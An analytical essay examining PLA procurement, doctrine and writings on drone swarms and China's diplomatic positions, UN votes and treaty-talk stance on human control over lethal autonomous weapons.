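The PLA has not published any order that sets out who may release a swarm and within what limits. Such an order, if it exists, would settle most of the question about the engagement decision. Chinese military tenders are public, as are articles in which officers and researchers argue about how to fight.

### What the PLA asks companies for

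For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

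The study covers command, intelligence and targeting. It largely leaves out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to analyse separately, and it found no requests for major weapons systems. Its small number of swarm requests is therefore not evidence that the PLA has little interest in armed swarms.

Most of the targeting requests concern the first three steps of the kill chain (find, fix and track), and a few concern damage assessment, which leaves a gap where the engagement decision falls. This could mean that the military wants software to look for targets and people to decide on attacks. It could also mean that the military orders its firing software through classified contracts, which the study could not include.

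Some requests are for technology that could operate close to the moment of attack. For example, the PLA asked for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. A missile that does this after launch does part of the target identification when people may be unable to correct it.

Another request was for "target recognition and de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". This is one of the few examples in the study where the targets are clearly people. Software might find a soldier under a hedge but be unable to tell whether the soldier is badly wounded or trying to surrender. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking in either case. However, the request may have been only for reconnaissance.

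The word "target" in these translations needs some care too. Probasco and colleagues note that the Chinese term, *mubiao*, can also mean any object that software detects, as in the ordinary computer-vision task of object detection. They raise this about requests concerning space, but the word is just as ambiguous on the ground. (It is also the word that CETC's engineer used on television to mean "goal".)

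The request most relevant to swarms was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). "Control" could mean many things here, as it could for the 200 drones on Chinese television. If one person approved 80 strikes in turn, at ten seconds each, it would take more than 13 minutes.

The Earth's curvature also makes communication difficult at this distance. For an antenna on a ten-metre mast to have a direct line to an aircraft 320 kilometres away, the aircraft must fly at an altitude of at least about 5,600 metres. Small drones usually fly much lower, so the system would need relay aircraft, satellites, or drones that can continue without contact. The PLA also asked for ways to move data within mixed swarms and for algorithms to counter jamming, which suggests that it is trying to keep the links working. Better links would allow a person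 to approve each attack, although the PLA might not require that approval.

### Software for officers the PLA does not trust

Many requests are for decision support systems, which gather information and propose actions. Other militaries buy these too, but Probasco and colleagues think they especially appeal to the PLA, which sees them as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers.

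Requiring an officer's approval can prevent a mistaken strike only if the officer is willing to overrule the software, for example when it labels a water tanker a missile launcher. An army that bought the software because it doubted its officers' judgment may not encourage them to overrule it. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that an adviser had undergone extensive testing. A PLA lieutenant would be under much stronger pressure to defer if superiors trusted the software more than the lieutenant's judgment.

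### From a request to a working weapon

After a military unit publishes a request, companies bid, the winner builds a prototype, and the unit tests it. The PLA might buy it in quantity, write rules for it and train people to use it only after those tests. The work can stop at any of these stages. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think they were often experiments, possibly with low expectations for each. They could not determine which requests led to a product the PLA adopted.

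Contracts are a step closer to delivery than requests. In another study, CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years. An award notice is good evidence that the PLA chose a supplier and committed money, but the supplier can still fail to deliver. Dividing 2,857 by 9,000 doesn't give the share of requests that led to contracts, because the awards may stem from requests outside the larger collection. An award from January 2023, for instance, probably stems from a request made in 2022.

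The short deadlines also matter for human control. A company with four months to deliver a target recogniser can train it on pictures of launchers and show that it finds them, but has much less time to collect pictures, including in rain and at dusk, of things that might be mistaken for launchers, such as water tankers and cranes. An officer who receives the system needs to know how often it is wrong, and a quickly built prototype may come without a reliable estimate.

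### Where intelligentized warfare puts people

The PLA calls the kind of war it is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare. T2COM's *UAS Revolution Advances* (2025), a US Army publication, compares it with the earlier "informationized" warfare, in which an army gains an advantage by passing information faster. Intelligentized warfare adds AI, uncrewed systems and advanced computing, so that forces also decide faster and machines act with more autonomy. The PLA intends to complete the change by 2035.

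Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reviewed the Chinese debate and found that PLA authors expect "human-machine cooperative decision-making" to become the norm, with AI and commanders making up for each other's weaknesses. They expect uncrewed systems to do most of the fighting at the front and people to withdraw to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns, meaning large sets of operations such as an island landing.

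This division of labour leaves out the most important decision here, whether to strike a particular target. A general who commands a landing from the rear decides which beach to attack and when. Whether a drone should strike a long truck on a valley road is a tactical matter several levels below, and the general will probably never hear about it. A PLA author can therefore sincerely write that people will remain in command of intelligentized war while expecting software to identify the truck.

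Chinese commentary similarly distinguishes AI in headquarters from AI in weapons. Defense One (2025) described PLA hopes for "intelligentized operational command", in which software combines data from many sources and predicts what will happen, and separately for "shallow AI" in drones and existing weapons. The command software advises a person, but when the AI is in the attacking weapon, there may be no time for it to do so.

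The October 2024 passage that Chin quoted belongs to this literature. In Inbox.lv's version, it says AI will bring a style of warfare based on algorithms, with unmanned systems as the main force and "swarm operations as the primary mode of fighting". Inbox.lv attributes the passage only to a group of Chinese military theorists and names no journal or book, so its authority is unclear. It would carry more weight in a textbook of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences than in a newspaper column.

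The statement would be a prediction even if it appeared in a textbook. The theorists compared AI with gunpowder, which China invented but which many Chinese believe other countries put to better military use. People make that comparison when they want their own side to move faster. The phrase "based on algorithms" could cover anything from keeping formation to firing, so the quoted words don't establish who would approve an attack.

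Specialists from the Academy of Military Sciences were more cautious in an article the same year for The Paper, a Shanghai news site. They called autonomous uncrewed platforms the preferred equipment of intelligent warfare but warned that the platforms were not ready to replace most soldiers on a battlefield.

### What swarms would do in a landing on Taiwan

That article is one of dozens that Ditter (2025) surveyed in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study first published in July 2025 by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Ditter mainly concludes that the PLA is developing swarms with an invasion or blockade of Taiwan in mind. The articles surveyed describe the swarms' tasks in enough detail to see where engagement decisions would arise.

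The most useful of these writings, a 2020 article from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), divides a landing into three phases.

| Phase | Tasks for the swarm | Where someone or something must decide on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the sea | Watch the enemy and the sea, deliver medicine, food and equipment | Nowhere |
| Landing | Report small changes to the command post, lure and jam radars, strike fortifications and hidden strongholds | Strikes on strongholds |
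| After landing | Clear obstacles, warn of attacks, find targets for long-range weapons, lead the most dangerous assaults, protect crewed aircraft | Most of the tasks, including finding targets for others |

Many of the tasks on this list do not involve a decision to kill. Strikes on fortifications are also less troubling, because a bunker does not move and an officer can approve the strike days in advance. Nobody can approve a strike in advance on a hidden stronghold that was unknown before the landing, so either a person has to look at the drone's picture during the battle or the software has to decide.

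A reconnaissance swarm that finds targets for long-range weapons can determine much of the decision about what to attack. An artillery crew 50 kilometres away sees coordinates and a label. If the swarm's software attached the wrong label, the crew may order fire because of a software error.

According to the NUDT paper, Chinese research on using swarms this way was still theoretical. By 2022, two PLA members and a co-author from the Jiangsu Institute of Automation had proposed a structure in which a command ship directs the helicopters, surface ships and uncrewed craft, and receives everything they observe for "unified situation processing". The command ship is an obvious place for people to approve attacks, but also an obvious target. If an enemy jams or sinks it, the drones need one of the instructions for a lost link described earlier.

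Chinese accounts of a PLA exercise in July 2021 differ on whether a drone swarm only found targets or also attacked them, which makes it hard to tell what swarms already do. State television reported that an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army had used the swarm in a practice island landing, where the drones detected the enemy and combat troops then carried out the strikes. According to a later account in Weapon, a popular military magazine sponsored by the arms maker Norinco, some of the drones "launched suicide attacks". As Ditter reports them, neither account makes clear who chose the targets.

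The most ambitious plan is a June 2024 simulation led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer. Chen's team simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. They used only uncrewed aircraft and missiles because the defenders' mobile launchers were scattered, well hidden and quick to move. Targets like these are the hardest to approve in advance. As a check, small drones fly in for a closer look when the large ones cannot see a target well enough. This would help to tell a tanker from a launcher, whether a person or a machine examines the images.

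### The weaknesses Chinese authors admit

Chinese authors openly discuss communications as a weakness of drone swarms. One group, writing about how to defeat enemy swarms, observed that a swarm's function is "limited or even useless" when communication is blocked. The same would be true of China's own swarms. Another author, drawing lessons for China from the war in Ukraine, listed insufficient communications among the problems to study.

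Wu Minwen, a senior colonel and professor at NUDT, counted "algorithmization" among the main advantages of swarms, meaning that algorithms take over the processing of more information than a human operator could handle. Wu worried that an enemy might decipher the algorithms, and every remedy Wu proposed was a form of encryption.

Encryption would help stop an enemy from reading the swarm's communications or taking it over, but it would not stop the algorithm from mistaking a family's van for a military vehicle. The weaknesses that Ditter reports do not include mistaken attacks on civilians. That may partly reflect the survey's purpose, which was to warn the US Navy about Chinese swarms, but the Chinese authors could have raised the subject when they discussed targeting on an inhabited island.

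### Why speed and jamming favour machines

An article in People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper, makes a military case for handing more decisions to machines. The article, which Erickson (2024) published in translation, says that ordinary uncrewed systems adapt poorly because they depend on fixed programs or an operator's commands, and that more autonomous systems would be better at sudden strikes. It treats the operator's link to the weapon as a handicap that jamming makes worse.

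Human control also becomes harder if the number of drones grows and the number of command nodes does not, because each drone then gets less of a person's attention. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, discusses a March 2026 PLA Daily article that proposed winning "by quantity", with cheap, mass-produced drones in place of a few expensive systems. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) traces PLA discussion of a single command node for dozens of drones back to at least 2020.

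Using many drones does not in itself require letting software choose targets. Chinese authors often cite an American simulation in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. An officer can designate a destroyer once and send eight drones or eighty at it. The pressure to delegate target selection to software becomes strong when there are many targets that hide and move, as in Chen's blockade. Chen's team also found that once the force had reached a certain size, adding drones did not necessarily improve results, which casts doubt on the idea of winning by quantity.

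Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported that a 2026 PLA Daily commentary described AI-driven warfare as being at a "turning point" and the PLA's adoption of AI as "inevitable". The commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran and urged the PLA to move faster.

PLA Daily (2020) had itself described the trap in this kind of reasoning six years earlier. Its article compared military AI to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Countries know that the systems are not yet robust or predictable, but no great power dares to fall behind, so each accepts risks that it would prefer everyone to avoid. Human approval is an obvious safeguard to lose this way, because an army that keeps it while its opponent drops it will be slower, at least in engagements where seconds count.

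### The argument from party control

However, some argue that the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to let drones act alone because it insists on controlling its army. A party committee inside each PLA unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, so even a colonel cannot act alone.

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined whether the PLA will adopt mission command, which leaves more of the method to subordinates. They found a conflict in the PLA's own writings. Some Chinese researchers favour this kind of delegation because they expect future war to demand more decisions than a headquarters can make, but according to RAND, it clashes with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

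The debate over how much freedom to give frontline commanders became unusually open in 2026. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily ran at least four articles on giving them more between 30 July and November. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. If a request passes through four levels and takes three minutes at each, the answer arrives after 12 minutes, too late to hit a launcher that needs only ten to set up, fire and drive away. Shi and Zhao proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once the situation settles, with campaigns and strategy remaining under central command.

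On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to share information about targets. They describe an arrangement in which Ukrainian troops can strike without asking again if the target is in their assigned area and they received the authority beforehand. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. Their article appeared on the newspaper's page about foreign militaries, where an author can praise a foreign practice without openly calling for China to adopt it.

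American analysts doubt that the Party will let officers decide, according to DroneXL. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) offers some contrary evidence, noting that China's political leaders have long worried about over-centralised command. Still, four newspaper articles show only that the Party tolerates the discussion, and for now the analysts seem more likely to be right.

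Even if they are right that a Chinese captain will have to ask before striking, the same may not be true of a Chinese swarm, because the debate about Delta is only about which person decides. The Party objects to independent officers because they have judgment and ambitions of their own and might use them against its wishes. Software has no ambitions, applies the rules that headquarters loaded, and records what it did. A party committee that distrusts its captains might well prefer a swarm with centrally written rules, and the PLA's wish to make up for its officers' weaknesses with software is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

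The proposals in PLA Daily would also have different effects if the PLA applied them to machines. An engineer could program the rule "Strike inside this area, under authority granted beforehand" into a drone almost word for word. A Ukrainian soldier who follows that rule still looks at the target and can hold fire, whereas the drone has only its recognition software. Authority that widens automatically under sudden threat gives a lieutenant more room to judge, but for a swarm it would mean dropping human approval during a surprise attack, when a mistake is most likely. Shi and Zhao made the proposal for units of soldiers, and nothing indicates that they had drones in mind.

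The argument from party control is strongest for decisions with large political consequences. Beijing would surely want to decide whether to sink an American ship, and the 2020 article in PLA Daily warned that misjudgments by autonomous systems at the strategic level could be devastating. The argument is much weaker for routine strikes on targets such as trucks in a war that the Party has already ordered.

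### Central control and the protection of civilians

Even where the Party has humans make the decision, civilians may be no safer. Political control is meant to ensure that an attack serves the leadership's aims. The law of armed conflict requires that the target be military and that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive, and a committee with full control over its forces can still approve a strike that violates both rules.

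Centralisation can also leave the decision-maker with worse information. An official four levels up sees a picture several minutes old and a summary that other people wrote, while a soldier near the road can see children getting out of a vehicle. Even if the Party does not trust the captain on the scene, he may be a better safeguard for civilians than a committee of trusted officials.

Central orders can also protect civilians, if the leadership wants them to. Headquarters could forbid swarms to attack within a kilometre of a hospital by loading that boundary into all the drones at once, which would be more reliable than teaching the rule to thousands of soldiers. It is not known whether Chinese swarms carry any such rule.

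### Chinese texts on the final decision

PLA writers have often promised that people will make the final decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, observes that PLA Daily repeats this reassurance whenever it discusses AI and command, and thinks the promise may be getting harder to keep.

In a PLA Daily article published on 22 July 2026, Tu Yike, Song Keyang and Yang Zhibo (2026) describe autonomous drones that can hide behind enemy lines, find a valuable target, attack it without waiting for instructions and then assess the damage. They warn that if machines are given the "right to fire", a misjudgment by the algorithm could be disastrous, and that a commander may see what the software recommends without understanding why. They also explain that checking infrared and radar data against each other lowers the risk of hitting friendly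 forces or civilian targets. They conclude that algorithms are tools and cannot replace people in making the final decision.

This comes close to requiring a human decision to fire, but the "final decision" could be either the decision to attack a particular truck or the decision to launch the operation. The Chinese phrase *wufa qudai* also means that algorithms are *unable* to replace people, which is a statement about ability. The stated reason is that software handles unfamiliar situations badly. That reason would weaken if the software improved, whereas a rule that a person *must* approve each attack would still apply.

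The article is also mainly about American, Turkish, Indian and Russian drones. The marine commander Wang Rui reportedly said that deadly force needs human approval, which would be more direct evidence about China if it were better sourced. The 2020 PLA Daily article is less direct, because its warning that human supervision might weaken greatly or vanish is a forecast rather than a rule.

Open rejections of human approval are also hard to find. The People's Navy article treats dependence on an operator as a weakness, but it doesn't argue that nobody should approve the attack. Letting the drone plan its own approach after an operator confirms the target would address much of the article's complaint. More often, authors write at length about how a swarm finds, shares and strikes targets without saying whether anyone approves the strike. They may assume that an officer will, or that nobody will.

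The PLA's binding rules are in its regulations and operational outlines, so none of these texts is doctrine in the strict sense. The PLA issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020 but has not published the text. PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so an article there is unlikely to contradict Party policy, but a signed article still commits only the people who signed it. An engineer's simulation in a technical journal carries even less authority. A staff officer writing rules for a real swarm could find support in this literature for either requiring human approval or omitting it.

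## China's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons

China's diplomats have written more specifically about the human role than its military authors have. In August 2022 they submitted the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The paper proposes which of these weapons states should ban and which they may keep. It states the government's position but, as a negotiating proposal, doesn't bind the PLA.

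### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China sorts autonomous weapons into two categories and lists five basic traits of the "unacceptable" ones. Such a weapon carries a lethal payload and operates without "human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Nobody can end the operation once it has started. The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It also learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected, which China calls "evolution".

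Under China's position, "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they are "always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict, including its rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions.

China suggests banning autonomous weapons that have all five traits it considers unacceptable, through a treaty like the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate acceptable autonomous weapons.

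China also argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. But two paragraphs later it lists the links of that chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, and reconnaissance is surely observation. The inconsistency matters for swarms because some Chinese plans for a landing on Taiwan use drones to find targets for long-range weapons, so a labelling error in an unarmed drone could still kill people.

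### A swarm that fits neither category

Suppose an officer sends out twelve armed drones and authorises attacks on missile launchers and air-defence radars. The software chooses which vehicles to attack, and for ten minutes the officer can cancel any attack by radio. Then a jammer cuts the link, and the drones keep choosing and attacking targets for another half hour until their batteries run out. No public source shows that a Chinese swarm behaves this way, but engineers could program one to keep attacking after it loses its link.

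| Trait of an unacceptable weapon | Does this swarm have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | The drones carry warheads |
| No human control during the whole task | Probably not | The officer could intervene for ten minutes |
| No way to terminate | Open to dispute | A stop command exists, but jamming blocks it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | The software looks only for launchers and radars |
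| Evolution | No | The software does not change during the flight |

Whether humans have control depends on when a "task" begins. China writes elsewhere in the paper of missions "assigned by human beings", so assigning the mission presumably doesn't count as control during the task. If it did, no weapon that a soldier launches could meet the requirement that human control be absent from the entire process. On a literal reading of that requirement, the officer's ten minutes of supervision do count as control.

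Termination is harder to judge. If the enemy had started jamming at launch, nobody could have stopped the swarm at any point, so the same drones would have the trait on one day and lack it on another. It makes more sense to judge the design, but then a manufacturer could keep a weapon out of the ban by adding a stop command that works only until somebody jams it.

Even if the swarm is judged to have both of the doubtful traits, it has only three of the five and falls outside the proposed ban. Frequent mistakes would not bring it under the ban. Under China's wording, indiscriminate killing means attacking whatever is there, so a swarm that searches for launchers doesn't have that trait, even if it mistakes one water tanker in 20 for a launcher.

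The swarm also fails the standard for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend it from the eleventh minute on and the standard's wording, "always" and "at any time", contains no exception for jamming. China asks states to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but this swarm fits neither category.

Paragraph 11 of the paper introduces the five traits with the words "include but not limited to", which may allow a state to add a sixth, such as "nobody can suspend it". That would close the gap only if a single serious trait were enough to make a swarm unacceptable, and China's text doesn't settle whether it is. Paragraph 12 proposes a ban only on weapons with all five traits. If a weapon must have every trait on the list, adding another makes the ban narrower.

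Different facts would change the result.

| Change to the swarm | Inside the proposed ban? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fly home as soon as the link fails | No | Yes, if they do so reliably and their attacks are lawful |
| After jamming, drones attack only vehicles that the officer already approved | No | Not on a literal reading, since nobody can call off the attack |
| Drones attack any vehicle they find | No, because they still do not learn | No |
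| Drones have no link from launch, attack anything and learn in unexpected ways | Yes | No |

The "at any time" requirement looks too strict when applied to vehicles that the officer has already approved. Radar-homing missiles already in use would also fail it if nobody could recall them after launch. China surely doesn't mean to condemn those missiles, so the requirement probably has exceptions that the paper doesn't state.

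Any such exception would have to be very wide to cover what some Chinese engineers want. Zhang Wei, the CETC engineer in the Atlas broadcast, said that a goal was for drones to finish a task together with no signal and "have the final say themselves". Nobody could suspend those drones, so they would not be acceptable weapons under the standard China proposed in Geneva. The conflict is between a proposal and an ambition, so it doesn't show that the PLA has broken any promise.

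### Whether the definition is too narrow

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum criticised the five-trait test in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026). He argues that China, by requiring all five traits at once, has drawn a "remarkably narrow line" that leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which it is developing itself. Such weapons could still fail to tell civilians from combatants, particularly in cluttered surroundings. He adds that responsibility for an unlawful attack becomes harder to assign when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous.

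The valley-road swarm supports his main point, and so does existing law. The law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, so a weapon that kills regardless of target is illegal whatever its other traits. A ban that applies only when all five traits are present would therefore cover only weapons that no army may lawfully use. It could add to existing law if it also prohibited developing or owning them. But few commanders would want a drone with unpredictable abilities that might attack their own troops, so armies would give up very little under the ban.

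Mako is less convincing on the weapons that would remain legal. He writes that they may include autonomy as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, which he considers closer to supervision by a human on the loop than to human approval of every target. That comparison is fair, since an operator who can suspend a weapon at any time is on the loop. But "appropriate" makes the condition sound looser than it is in the 2022 paper, which requires control at all times. The paper is loose because it lets each government decide how to apply that condition to its own weapons.

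Chinese delegates have defended the definition against the charge that it is narrow, although not in reply to Mako. For *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed some of them about the five traits, which China had first proposed in almost the same words in 2018. The delegates expected rapid technical progress to make weapons with no human oversight possible soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

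Their expectation is reasonable, and states can ban a weapon before it is in use, but this answers only part of the criticism. A weapon with no human oversight could still attack only listed types of target and run software that never changes. It would then lack two of the five traits and remain legal under the proposed treaty, so the definition would not cover even the American weapons that worried the delegates.

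Researchers disagree about why China holds this position. Mako sees it as a low-risk stance for Beijing. Qiao-Franco and Bode put more weight on competing groups within China, since people working in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy have different ideas of human control and push for different positions. Both explanations could be right. Diplomats could sincerely want a ban on uncontrollable weapons while the defence ministry makes sure the ban doesn't affect anything it plans to buy.

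### Support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature"

Judging by its early papers, China was the first large military power to sound enthusiastic about regulating autonomous weapons. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that at a conference in December 2016 China declared its support for a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Lawfare already saw "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's position. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, from the same conference, made agreement on definitions and scope a precondition for discussing anything else and called for a strict definition of the human role instead of vague concepts.

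China has repeated both its support for a binding instrument and its precondition in later statements. In October 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement calling it "necessary to negotiate and reach" such an instrument "when conditions are ripe". A year later, in the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature". "Ripe" and "mature" are probably translations of the same Chinese word. In the 2025 statement, China also said that consensus on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of regulation has to come first.

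There is a good argument for settling the definition first, because negotiators can't easily agree on a ban without knowing which weapons it would cover. But diplomats could also settle the definition during the negotiations. The expert group decides by consensus, so the condition China has set can't be met without China's own agreement. If China rejects every definition broader than its own, the condition will never be met, and China can go on supporting a treaty without negotiating one. The United States and Russia can block agreement in the same way.

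China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted in November for the annual meeting of CCW member states, mostly concerns the convention as a whole and China's help with clearing landmines. One paragraph covers military AI and supports further talks in the expert group "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper doesn't repeat the five traits, mention a binding instrument or demand human control over weapons. These omissions are weak evidence that China's position changed, since its October statement was only a month old and the paper refers readers to earlier Chinese position papers. Mako found the five-trait threshold unchanged through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

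China also demands human control in most of its other statements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China submitted to the UN that April, says that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people always bear the final responsibility. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked for control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

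On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin addressed the decision to engage a target more directly than Chinese diplomats usually do, warning that giving algorithms the power of life and death over people would erode ethical restraint and responsibility in war. The warning carries some weight because the ministry represents the PLA in public. But Jiang was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and he criticised a practice without setting out a rule for Chinese forces.

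None of these statements defines "under human control". The officer who launches the valley-road swarm controls where it goes and what types of vehicle it may attack. A Chinese official could truthfully call that human control, but a critic could point out that nobody controls the drones after the tenth minute. In 2016 China wanted a strict definition of the human role, which would settle whether this swarm is under human control, but it has not supplied one.

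Chinese writers may mean control by the Party when they refer to human control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, examined official, military and academic texts and identified three main principles: "the primacy of Party-led human control", a preference for ethical rules based on national sovereignty, and a deliberate use of ambiguity. A swarm that follows rules from headquarters could satisfy the first principle and still fail the 2022 paper's requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time.

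### China's votes in the General Assembly

China has been more reserved in its UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons than in its statements. The Assembly's resolutions on these weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
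| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| Military AI in general, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| AI in nuclear command systems, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained |

China abstained on the 2023 draft resolution, although the text made few demands. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the draft stressed an urgent need to address the problems these weapons raise and requested a report from the Secretary-General on the views of states and others. Another resolution, in December 2024, created a new forum for discussion under UN auspices. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the result as 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, but these totals do not show how China voted.

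The 2025 resolution is the best test of China's support for a treaty. It called on the CCW's member states to work towards completing the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), China abstained, about a month after supporting a binding instrument in principle. Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution left the work with the CCW, which China calls the most appropriate forum, and did not demand immediate negotiations, both of which should have suited China. China may have thought the text moved too fast, or disliked the encouragement to hold further exchanges that might take place outside the CCW.

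The UN library catalogue's record for the General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China as an additional sponsor. However, the sponsor note refers to the Assembly's 51st meeting, and the vote took place at the 52nd. The note also lists Russia, which voted against the resolution, and Nicaragua, which abstained. It almost certainly belongs to a different resolution, so it is not evidence that China sponsored this one.

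The United Nations names only the states that opposed or abstained on the broader resolution about military AI. China is in neither group, so it either voted in favour, which is much more likely, or did not vote. The resolution only arranged informal talks in Geneva.

The nuclear resolution demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained. Xi Jinping had agreed with US President Joe Biden a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the abstention should not be read as support for letting software launch them. But it does suggest that China is more willing to endorse human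 control in its own words than in a text that other states have written.

### The summit in A Coruña

China had another chance to endorse such a text at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, less than two weeks after Chin's article appeared. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries present signed the final document, but China and the United States did not. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, up from 35, and still doesn't include China. According to RSIS, China endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 but not the second's in 2024.

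REAIM (2026), which China declined to sign, asks states to ensure that AI systems which advise commanders "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the system's function and human factors such as fatigue. It does not commit states to keeping a human in the loop, and nothing in it would prohibit the valley-road swarm. At the summit, the Chinese delegation went further, at least in words. Its leader, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, wanted weapon systems to "always remain under human control", according to the ministry's account as translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

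So the refusal to sign is poor evidence that China rejects human control. China's official reasons are unclear. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, thought that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance. Jin also wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it independently. This is a reporter's explanation, but it is plausible, and the last reason is about keeping options open.

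The REAIM document is more demanding than China's own statements in its practical advice. It recommends that states keep audit trails for military AI, report incidents, set out clear chains of command and establish procedures for investigating what went wrong. If the valley-road swarm destroyed a water tanker, such records could show which officer had authorised the target types, when the link failed and how the software had classified the truck. The recommendations are voluntary, so China could have signed without promising to publish any of this. Li told the summit that China would keep its policies transparent while it advanced military intelligentization, but the PLA has still not published its rules on who may release a swarm.

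## The treaty talks of 2026 and the problem of checking compliance

China did not sign the A Coruña document in February 2026, but it took part in the treaty talks in Geneva, which were in the last year of a three-year mandate. The Group of Governmental Experts had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning a list of provisions that states could later turn into a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. The group met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, and reported in November to the Review Conference of the CCW's 128 member states.

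### How the experts reached consensus

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised his draft after each round of talks. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that he explained one set of changes to observers in January, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, covered the debate on the draft in March. A new version followed in June. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Those 66 are just over half the membership, but the group decides by consensus, so a single objector can block negotiations.

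Consensus also affected the text's content. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December 2025, said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch deleted the later version of this paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report over it. A ban on manufacture would have applied to a swarm still in the factory, whereas a rule on use applies only once an army sends it out.

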